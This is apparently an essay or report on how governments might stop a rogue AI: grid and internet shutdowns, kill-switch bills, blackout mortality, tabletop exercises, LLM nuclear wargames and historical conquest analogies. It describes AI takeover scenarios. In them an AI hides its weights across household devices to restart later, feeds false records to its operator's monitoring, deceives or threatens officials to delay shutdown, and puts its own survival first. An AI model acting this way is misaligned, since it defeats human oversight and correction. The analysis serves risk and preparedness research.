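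Automatic triggers are much more dangerous for Class 2, because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher would consider them only in extreme cases, such as when loss of control had already weakened people's ability to respond. In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Rosenfeld (2026) goes much further and proposes mechanical breakers that would automatically cut power to the internet in an emergency. An AI couldn't use persuasion or bribery to stop a breaker from tripping, but an AI or a terrorist group that learned what tripped it could cause a blackout on demand.

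Officials may also struggle to tell whether an incident is accidental or adversarial. The Hugging Face agents showed no sign of trying to overpower anyone, which suggests an accident, but they worked around obstacles as an adversary would, so a circuit breaker alone might not have been enough. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't settle how to tell the two kinds apart.

Stopping a hostile AI also doesn't get rid of it. In one of his examples, an AI splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a program that reads the news. When the news suggests that people are lifting their restrictions, the program restarts the AI. People would have to find every hidden copy before restoring the networks, or replace the hardware. Otherwise, they might have to keep some restrictions indefinitely. The length of the outage would then depend on how well the AI had hidden itself as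 well as how fast engineers could work.

### What a long outage would cost

Ordinary blackouts give some idea of how many people might die. On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) uses records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. It estimates that the blackout led to 167 extra deaths in Spain by the end of April 30 (95% credible interval 28 to 300). The official count was seven. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the estimated increase.

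*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain over three days, but the interval runs from −35 to 330, so chance could explain the whole increase. The paper found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. Some of those who died may have been so frail that they would have died a few days later anyway.

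The blackout also interrupted the reports of deaths that García-García and colleagues rely on, and the connection stayed down for a few days. This is a mild example of Vermeer's worry that people who shut down their own infrastructure may lose track of both the AI and how much harm they are doing.

Results from other blackouts vary widely. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a 25% rise in non-accidental deaths during the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, and increases of 2 to 6% after smaller outages in New York City. They also cite a rise of about 11% over three days for a 2019 blackout in Tokyo after a typhoon. Yet *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of the Tokyo area, found that outages had little effect on deaths. It notes that the season, time of day and cause all matter.

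None of these figures is a good guide to a shutdown lasting weeks. Scaling up the Spanish estimate in proportion to time gives about 12,000 deaths for a month without power, but the true number could be far higher. Hospitals can run on generators for ten hours and families can eat the food they have at home, but after a month, fuel, medicine and clean water could all be running out. Spain could also get help from elsewhere, which might not be available if many countries had shut down their grids. On the other hand, a government that planned a shutdown could warn people and keep power on for hospitals. The Spanish data are more useful for showing that a short blackout causes deaths that officials don't count than for predicting the toll of a long one.

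The harm from losing the internet is even harder to estimate. Egypt's government cut off most of the country's access for several days in 2011, but banks and suppliers in other countries kept working. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause enormous shortages because supply chains depend on it heavily, but he does not estimate how many people would die.

### Cutting the power may not stop the AI

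A blackout meant to stop an AI would hurt the people who lose power and may not stop the AI. Colgan and colleagues describe two recent events in which data centers lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 data center projects that will get most of their power on site, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity.

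If an AI were running at such sites, switching off a regional grid would black out homes at once and leave the AI running. But the sites would still need fuel. When the gas turbines at an off-grid data center in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July 2026, it switched to diesel generators. Stopping gas and diesel deliveries to a few data centers would take longer than switching off the grid, but it would do far less damage to everyone else.

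Colgan and colleagues say American officials also couldn't legally order a fast power cut. They put disconnection from the grid at the top of a ladder of six responses because it is the least precise and most costly. Lower steps include revoking the AI's passwords, having its developer shut it down, and having the data center's operator switch off the building.

The proposed power cut is for a moderately dangerous AI on known hardware, because officials might ignore the law in a threat to civilization. In the example, a company adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space. The AI breaks into several hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the company false records, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's original developer can't turn it off because it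 doesn't control the hardware.

Colgan and colleagues add that an AI might itself cause the delay by deceiving or threatening the people who could order the shutdown. If it can move to other computers faster than people can find it and issue an order, cutting the power probably won't work.

### The argument over kill switches

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make some of the less destructive steps easier. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a model took a risky action that its developer hadn't intended (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in mid-September. The British government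 rejected calls for a kill switch that month, according to Hale (*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026).

Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen oppose the American bill in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They argue that a kill switch wouldn't fix the problem its supporters worry about and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They prefer rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. They have a point about infrastructure, because an order that stopped a widely used model would also stop any hospital system that relied on it. Hackers would also have a strong motive to seize the switch. A switch held by the developer can't stop copies running on other people's machines.

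But these objections are strongest against a single switch for a model that everyone uses, and weaker against several switches that each stop a particular agent, customer account or building. Those narrower switches are probably enough for incidents like those of 2026. Vermeer told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents so far.

It is also unclear who should decide, and on what evidence. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers haven't settled who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off or when that would be justified. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Officials would probably have to choose under pressure, as players did in the RAND exercise on rogue AI agents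 described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025).

Gruetzemacher proposes that people use a given class of response only when the incident would cause about as much damage as the response. This rule is a sensible start, but it leaves out the chance that the response fails or that the alarm is false.

Suppose a shutdown would kill 10 million people, and a takeover would kill 4 billion, about half of humanity, as in Greenblatt's average estimate. If the shutdown had a 10% chance of stopping a real takeover, it would save 400 million lives on average in that case. It would be worth ordering if the chance that a takeover was under way were above 2.5%. If the shutdown had only a 1% chance of working, that threshold would rise to 25%.

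This kind of arithmetic can justify terrible mistakes. A government that acted every time the chance reached 2.5% would be responding to a false alarm 39 times out of 40, and would kill 10 million people each time. The calculation also leaves out people's ability to keep responding after a failed shutdown. So uncertainty about whether drastic measures work is a strong argument against using them, even when the threat is enormous.

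### Food, medicine and power as deterrents

Preparing for a shutdown lowers this threshold. If local power supplies and stores of food and medicine cut the deaths from 10 million to 1 million, the threshold falls from 2.5% to 0.25%. Officials could then act earlier and on weaker evidence.

A government that threatens to shut off its own country's power to stop an AI takeover is threatening to hurt itself, so the AI might reasonably expect it to back down. Gruetzemacher argues that the threat becomes more credible if the public can survive the shutdown, so stockpiles could help deter an attack as well as reduce suffering after one.

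He thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already worked out ways to feed people after global disasters, though he says no government has acted on their findings. He also mentions the supply of medicines, and natural gas for heating in cold countries.

However, if shutdowns become easier and governments act on weaker evidence, they will also shut down more AI systems that were behaving well. An AI that expects this has less to lose by attacking, as in Saklakov's model. Stockpiles are therefore more likely to deter an attack if people also get better at telling a hostile AI from a harmless one. Gruetzemacher's argument about deterrence depends on this kind of detection, but his framework leaves it out.

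Even so, the case for preparing is much stronger than the case for the most drastic measures. Food reserves and backup power would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. Other RAND researchers recommend resilience for reasons that don't depend on an AI rebellion. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience should be at the center of national AI strategy because so many systems will come to rely on AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) focuses mainly on hostile states with advanced AI.

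Vermeer similarly argues for planning with other countries in advance. He studied measures the United States could take alone, because a crisis might leave no time to negotiate. If governments had already agreed on what to do, each could isolate networks or shut down data centers on its own territory, and none would have to consider a nuclear pulse over another country. He also concludes that preventing such a crisis is paramount, since people may have no good way to end one.

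### The price of waiting

People could avoid most of this damage by stopping a dangerous AI before they depend on it, but they may have little reason to do so that early. Vermeer told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch even where one is easy to build, because shutting down a system disrupts their operations and puts them behind competitors. As more hospitals, banks and power companies rely on AI, the rest of society also becomes reluctant to shut it down.

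Suppose an AI takeover would do people 100 units of harm by permanently ending their control, and shutting down AI this year would do 1 unit. As people come to depend on AI, the harm from a shutdown doubles every two years. The chance of a takeover within the next two years starts at 0.5% and also doubles every two years. An official who weighs the harm from a shutdown against the expected harm from a takeover in the next two years would compare 1 with 0.5 now, and 32 with 16 after ten years. A shutdown never looks worthwhile to the official, even though the chance of a takeover at some point in those twelve years is about 28%.

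An official who looked at all twelve years together might stop AI at the start. That decision would be hard to defend, because it would mean giving up twelve years of benefits to avoid a danger that most voters couldn't yet see, and other countries might continue anyway. Public worry is not enough to settle the matter either. In a September 2026 poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, but only half said that development should pause.

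In this example, preparation could break the deadlock. If backups reduced the harm from a shutdown by 60%, to 0.4 in the first year, it would be less than the expected loss of 0.5, and the shutdown would be worthwhile from the start. But backups could also encourage people to hand more work to AI, since they would feel safer doing so. Backups also decay, so a hospital that can run without AI this year may not be able to in five years if the staff who remember how have left.

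Regular rehearsals would help prevent that. A hospital or power company could switch off its AI systems for one day each year and have its staff do the work. But rehearsals cost money, and a company that skips them can charge less than one that doesn't. Governments would probably have to require them, and start while enough people still knew how to do the work.

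## What officials and AI models do in simulated crises

RAND has rehearsed the decisions a government would face if AI agents attacked. Starting in spring 2025, Smith and colleagues ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times in two months. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Between 11 and 14 people played the US president's senior national security officials, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The group had to decide what to recommend to the president.

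Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues don't separate the officials' views from the analysts', so the results are a better guide to what occurs to informed people than to what a cabinet would decide.

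The crisis begins with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are reported around the world. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in game time, the players learn that AI agents outside human control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and started taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

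### China, terrorists or a rogue AI

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly ask for that help while mobilizing against China.

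Models of bargaining usually assume that each side knows whom it is facing, even if it may misjudge the other's strength. An AI trying to gain time would have good reason to leave evidence pointing to a rival government.

Players did think some steps were worth taking regardless of who was responsible: strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they also feared further attacks. The less they knew about what was coming, the more they favored aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. In the two-period bargaining example, by contrast, humans attack because they know they are losing ground.

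### Switching off only the dangerous machines

Players in all four runs wanted to shut down the riskiest systems and leave the rest running, but they doubted that the government could. It would need to know which systems were in use around the country and get the companies that owned them to cooperate at short notice. Many of the robots might come from foreign manufacturers. Some players thought each machine would need a physical switch, since a compromised machine might not respond to a command sent over a network. Players in two runs worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

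They had a similar problem with infrastructure. They wanted a list of what to unplug first and resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which wasn't detailed enough. They were also unsure how much their own emergency measures would harm the economy and society.

After learning that AI agents were responsible, every group wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who co-authored the exercise, doubts that such weapons would work. Some players in each run wanted to develop AI for cyberdefense. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the telephone and internet system, which the government would need to organize any of these responses.

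Because the agents were silent, players had to guess what they wanted, and asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's psychology. Without it, they didn't know what to offer the agents or which threats were likely to work. A real incident might leave more evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left many messages, but METR's investigators studied them only after the attack.

### Ordinary people taking action

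Two of the groups discussed how the public would react. At first they mainly wanted to prevent panic. Once they knew about the agents, they also considered what people might do to protect themselves. Some players thought the threat warranted a kind of civil defense, in which civilians might destroy potentially dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes could worsen the damage and wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Each group agreed only that the government would need a clear public message.

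After machines had killed 26 people, some people would probably start smashing robots whatever officials told them, so a government might not get to choose whether to fight. Such attacks would also make it harder to fight a limited war or keep a settlement, because the AI would have to decide whether the attacks meant the government had broken its word.

### How other exercises ended

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis exercise that the research organization ran in Washington on April 8, 2025. Players first received unclear intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system. Later they saw signs of foreign interference and heard that China might have developed AGI. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterward that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and he doubted that anyone could write one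 that covered them all.

The AI Futures Project runs a game based on *AI 2027* in which a player plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing that role at a table with about a dozen people, one of whom played the US president and another the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable in every round. A dice roll determined its values. It wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

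*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington that was also based on *AI 2027*. The AI went rogue so openly that the players had the clearest warning they could have hoped for. They responded by unplugging all the servers in every country, but this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off every AI that might have been able to fight it, and they largely agreed that it would probably find a way to regain power.

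That defeat was the players' judgment at the end, and nobody played out how the hidden AI would recover. It would have had very little computing power, while people still had their armies, factories and power plants. The exercise is better evidence for the narrower point that a worldwide shutdown may fail if it takes months.

One participant has described two more of the AI Futures Project's games. In the first, a competent US administration that took the danger very seriously led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the United States by supporting it. In the second, China had the competent and worried government, while the American companies and other players behaved roughly as people expect them to. China had far less computing power than the United States and little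 to offer in return for a pause. The AIs advised powerful people on every side and exploited the conflicts between them. The AIs won easily, even though missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power at one point.

These two games suggest that people do much better if the country with the most computing power acts early. But the organizers decided before play began which government would be competent and worried. The games illustrate what might follow from that choice, but they don't measure how likely a real government is to behave that way.

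RAND has also published exercises in which the danger comes from people misusing AI. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises on the Viral Uplift scenario, in which 119 participants faced a pandemic after someone accidentally released a virus designed with AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in a scenario where criminals used a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. Governments have long experience of epidemics and criminals, but much less of situations like Robot Insurgency, where the AI itself is the enemy.

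### AI models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Some researchers have let AI models make the decisions in simulated crises. The models play states or people facing hard choices, rather than AIs fighting humanity. The results may show how AI advisers would influence a government in a crisis, but they are much weaker evidence about what an AI would do to protect its own goals.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Then they announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

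| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. This partly supports Goldstein's suspicion that nuclear weapons may not seem special to AI systems. The models recognized the first use of nuclear weapons as an important threshold, but they crossed it readily. They were much more reluctant to start an all-out nuclear war, which only Gemini chose deliberately, and only once. AI systems might therefore observe some limits in a war, but not the ones people expect.

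GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of a simulated accident. Under the game's rules, any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than intended, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. In one, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and an accident turned them into total war. The players in RAND's exercise had a similar problem and wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

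Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes. With the payoffs in Clifton's example, a threat has to succeed about 29% of the time to be worth making, so threats with this success rate would have lost slightly more than they gained. No model made a concession, although eight of the options were concessions. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position.

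The rules may explain much of this. Each turn, the side that takes the more extreme action generally gains territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. A model that concedes therefore loses ground unless its opponent concedes at least as much. A human player who wanted to win might also learn never to concede. Payne offers other explanations, such as models treating any concession as ruinous to their reputation, but the experiment can't separate these from the effect of the rules.

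The rules don't explain why the models behaved so differently from one another. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, even when it was losing, and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games. With a deadline, it used these weapons in every game, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. A difference in win rate that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time in so few games, but the change in nuclear use is harder to attribute to chance. Payne suspects that training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this. He also notes that the games with deadlines had different storylines, which could explain part of the change.

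This fits the theory that a known end date makes peace less stable. It also means that an AI's good behavior in an open-ended test may not predict how it will behave when it has a week left to avoid losing something. But GPT-5.2 was playing a state about to lose territory, and an AI facing its own retirement might care more or less about what it stood to lose.

Believable threats and promises didn't reliably keep the peace. Two copies of Claude judged each other highly credible, but they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 judged each other about as credible and played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. These are single games, but the difference makes sense because credibility helps when each side believes the other will hold back and may make things worse when each expects an attack.

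### Cooperation in everyday disasters

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on a much wider range of conflicts. From a public catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks, they took those involving several parties and had GPT-5.1 turn them into short stories, each with the structure of a simple game. In one of the 1,535 stories left after filtering, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Each model decided for each side separately, and on average the two decisions gave the highest possible combined payoff in 61% of cases.

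| Game | The two sides' problem | Best joint outcome, average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by attacking, whatever the other does | 47% | 2%, 98% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match, but on different options | 47% | 23%, 68% |
| Stag hunt (assurance game) | Cooperation is best, but only if the other cooperates | 57% | 20%, 85% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to back down, and a clash is worst | 77% | 36%, 92% |
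| Coordination | Both just want to match | 80% | 50%, 92% |
| No conflict | None | 100% | 96%, 100% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%, so a forecast of what "AI" would do in Salib and Goldstein's game depends heavily on which model is playing. More capable models weren't consistently more cooperative. The models were playing copies of themselves, and when Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the average score fell by 6 points.

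The way the games were presented also affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the stories, the models reached the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often on average in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. When they gave the models only the numbers, the models chose the selfish equilibrium in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Officials who gave an AI adviser a payoff table could therefore get harsher advice than those who described the same crisis in words.

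Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve the results for six of the models by changing the instructions. The most effective change added a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side. This raised the share of best joint outcomes from 62% to about 93%. The result is encouraging for conflicts between AI systems, but a war between humans and AI might not have a mediator that both sides trusted.

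Some of the other changes backfired in Chicken. The share of games that ended in a clash rose from 6% to 26% when the two sides could exchange messages beforehand, and to 38% when they could sign contracts. Models often pressed ahead after hearing that the other side would back down. Reassurance that prevents war in an assurance game can therefore make a clash more likely in Chicken, so people would need to know which game they were in before promising an AI that they would show restraint. But the contracts existed only as descriptions in the models' instructions, so the result doesn't show that enforceable contracts would fail.

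### Why an exercise can't give the odds

Exercises can reveal gaps in preparation. Players found that they had no plan for shutting down selected machines, no backup communications they could trust, and no channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. Different groups kept finding the same gaps, which exist whether or not the scenario is likely. Girven, who works on the RAND series, therefore treats preparedness as something people have to practice.

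None of this shows how likely people are to resist an AI, or to succeed. Even if RAND had picked its four groups at random and all four had made the same choice, the 95% confidence interval for how often such groups would make that choice would run from about 40% to 100%. The players also had only two hours, and they didn't face the exhaustion of a real crisis or fear for relatives in Los Angeles. The exercise can't show which response would work either, because RAND wrote the second turn in advance, so the players' recommendations in the first turn could neither stop the AI nor make things worse.

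In games where someone plays the AI, decisions have consequences, but the result depends on how well that person plays. Adler remarks that a real superintelligence would make better plans than his. Players may also grant an imaginary superintelligence powers that no real system would have, as perhaps happened when they conceded defeat to a few hidden computers. These errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

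Replacing the human player with an AI model doesn't remove the problem. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, reports on a wargame about the defense of the Arctic in which a model played Russia against military attachés from NATO countries. The attachés and outside experts on Russia agreed about some aspects of the model's performance and disagreed about others. They could at least compare it with the real Russia, but experts judging a model that plays a hostile superintelligence would have no real one to compare it with.

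More careful experiments could still answer narrower questions. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues for designing wargames like scientific experiments, with controlled variables and enough runs to test a hypothesis, and for checking how AI players behave before relying on them. Smith and colleagues are considering a version of Robot Insurgency in which players can quickly identify the attacker. If RAND randomly assigned half of a large number of groups to that version, it could measure whether knowing who attacked makes people less aggressive.

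## What conquest, occupation, revolt and machine-breaking show

People in real conquests and revolts risked their lives, unlike players in an exercise. Writers on AI use these events to argue about who would win a conflict between humans and AI and how hard people would fight.

### Small forces that took over empires

In the early sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards took over the Aztec and Inca empires. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues from this in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that an AI wouldn't need godlike technology or vast resources to take over the world. He admits that he is not a historian.

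Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, by asking to see the emperor, then took him hostage and ruled through him. The Spaniards fought their way out of the city with heavy losses in 1520, but they came back and captured it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised to come in peace to a meeting with its emperor, then seized him there. Afonso de Albuquerque, Kokotajlo's third conqueror, took ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, sometimes against enemies with more cannons than he had.

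Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' better technology was not enough to explain their success. He gives much of the credit to their strategy and diplomacy, which they had practiced on other peoples, while the Aztecs and Incas had never faced such invaders. The conquerors also won even though they knew little about the places they attacked and were fighting one another. An AI only somewhat better than people at planning and persuasion might therefore be able to win from a small start.

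By Kokotajlo's own figures, though, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards made up about 1% of an army that may have been as large as the one it faced. Matthew Restall stresses the allies' role in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, writing that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, complains that earlier historians had already debunked most of the myths Restall attacks, which suggests that his account of the allies isn't eccentric.

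Kokotajlo gives the allies more weight in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and defeated rivals can become allies too. In his AI version, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the AIs end up as the real rulers.

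The Spanish conquest of Mexico seems more useful here as an example of alliance than as one of a tiny force beating an empire. Tlaxcala, an independent state surrounded by the Aztec empire, had long fought the Aztecs and joined Cortés against them. A commenter on the talk notes that the Tlaxcalans were treated better afterward than other native peoples, although the Spaniards broke treaties with their allies. A country that feared its neighbor more than it feared an AI might likewise side with the AI. The decisive resistance might then have to come from the AI's allies, while it still needed them.

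Matthew Barnett, who argues elsewhere for giving AI systems freedoms, objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. By some estimates, smallpox and other Old World diseases eventually killed as much as 90–95% of the native population, while Europeans had far more immunity. Kokotajlo answered that disease didn't help Albuquerque, and that an empire 10,000 times larger than the invading force would still be 1,000 times larger after losing 90% of its people. Barnett replied that such a society has also lost its leaders and its ability to act together.

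The timing partly supports both Kokotajlo and Barnett. Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and won over the Tlaxcalans before smallpox reached the Aztecs, so disease can't explain his early success. But it killed the next emperor, Cuitláhuac, in 1520, shortly before the final siege. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might need "times of chaos", but changed his mind after reading three long histories. If Barnett is right, we can learn a good deal from the conquest about what an AI with a pathogen could do, but little about whether a slightly cleverer AI could win.

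Resistance also continued long after the famous dates of conquest. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had made a puppet emperor, rebelled and wiped out four columns of their reinforcements. He failed to retake the capital, but an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. The last independent Maya kingdom fell in 1697. The Mapuche of southern Chile kept much of their land for as long as Spain ruled the rest of the country. They learned to fight on horseback, and they had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture.

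People who depended on one government or network would be in the Incas' position, while people with many separate ones would be closer to the Mapuche. But distance also protected the Mapuche, because Spain needed months to send orders or troops across the Atlantic. An AI could direct machines on every continent at once, so remote communities might not be able to hold out for centuries as the Mapuche did.

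### Why most people obey, and when they stop

An invader who wants to rule needs people to work and follow orders. At the start of the twentieth century, about a thousand senior officials of the Indian Civil Service governed some 300 million people in British India. Indians filled most of the lower posts and most of the army's ranks. In *Hind Swaraj* (1909), Gandhi argued that Indians had given their country to the English and kept them there by cooperating.

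People can obey an occupier without supporting it. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas found that civilians tend to collaborate with whichever side firmly controls their area, because it can protect and punish them. He also found that indiscriminate violence often backfires, because people who may be killed anyway gain little by obeying. An AI that punished only those who resisted might therefore face less resistance than one that killed at random.

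Most people would also rather not resist alone. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on, up to a person who waits for 99. The riot spreads to all 100. If the person who was waiting for one rioter waits for two instead, only one person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical.

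A calm population may therefore be one small change from revolt without its members or rulers knowing it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state with enough AI could predict unrest and stop it early. In Granovetter's crowd, such a state would have to find and bribe or detain only one or two people. But the crowd's sensitivity to individuals also makes prediction hard, since a small error about one person can lead the state to expect one rioter when 100 will riot.

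Refusal can work under a brutal occupation. In 1942 Vidkun Quisling's government in German-occupied Norway ordered teachers to join a Nazi-style organization, and most refused. The government arrested about a thousand of them and sent hundreds to forced labor in the Arctic, but the rest didn't give in, and within months it abandoned the plan. It had needed willing teachers to spread its ideas to children.

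Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They attribute the difference mainly to the number of participants, which averaged about 200,000 in non-violent campaigns and about 50,000 in violent ones. Far more people can join a boycott than a guerrilla army. Large peaceful crowds also make soldiers and police more likely to change sides.

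Critics dispute how much of the gap in success between non-violent and violent campaigns comes from the method itself. People may take up arms mostly where peaceful protest has already failed or looks hopeless, which would make violence look less effective than it is. The data also leave out campaigns that never grew large, and these may include many peaceful ones that the authorities crushed early. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) found that many supposedly non-violent campaigns included riots, and that rioting was associated with moves toward democracy. Chenoweth has also reported that success rates have fallen steeply. From 2010 to 2020, fewer than 34% of non-violent campaigns and about 8% of violent ones succeeded. Governments may have learned to respond better, which could explain part of the fall.

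Even the higher rates come from struggles against human governments, which need soldiers, officials and taxpayers. The philosopher Hannah Arendt, quoted in a Compact essay, held that power comes from people acting together and that "only the development of robot soldiers" could let one man rule by violence alone. Automated soldiers would remove the defections that help non-violent campaigns win.

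The removal of the Cherokee from the southeastern United States comes closer to that situation. The settlers wanted Cherokee land and had little use for Cherokee labor, so a strike would have done them almost no harm. The Cherokee used the courts, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. They also sent Congress a petition with more than 15,000 names. The army expelled them anyway in 1838, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 died. The settlers also greatly outnumbered the Cherokee, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of dependence.

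The political scientist Ralph Summy argued in 1994 that non-violence can work even against an extremely ruthless opponent, provided the opponent depends on the people resisting. If it doesn't, the resisters need to win over people it does depend on. For an AI, those might be the chip engineers and power-plant operators whose work it still needs. A general strike by everyone else, including these workers' families and neighbors, could matter mainly by persuading them to join. Once the AI needed nobody, non-cooperation would leave it no worse off.

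### When the AI is the one that rebels

Analogies to slave revolts and civil wars often reverse the roles, with people as the rulers and AI as the subordinate group. The comparison is as old as the word "robot", which comes from a Czech word for forced labor. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers rise up and kill everyone except one builder. They lose the gamble that Heninger warns of when they discover that they can't make more of themselves, because a woman has burned the only copy of the instructions.

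Eugene Genovese argued in *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979) that slave revolts were more likely where enslaved people heavily outnumbered their masters, worked in large groups and had wild country nearby to hide in, and where the rulers were divided. Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, met these conditions. Enslaved people made up almost nine-tenths of its population when they rose up in 1791, and France was in the middle of a revolution. The rebels won independence in 1804, after yellow fever had killed much of the army Napoleon sent against them.

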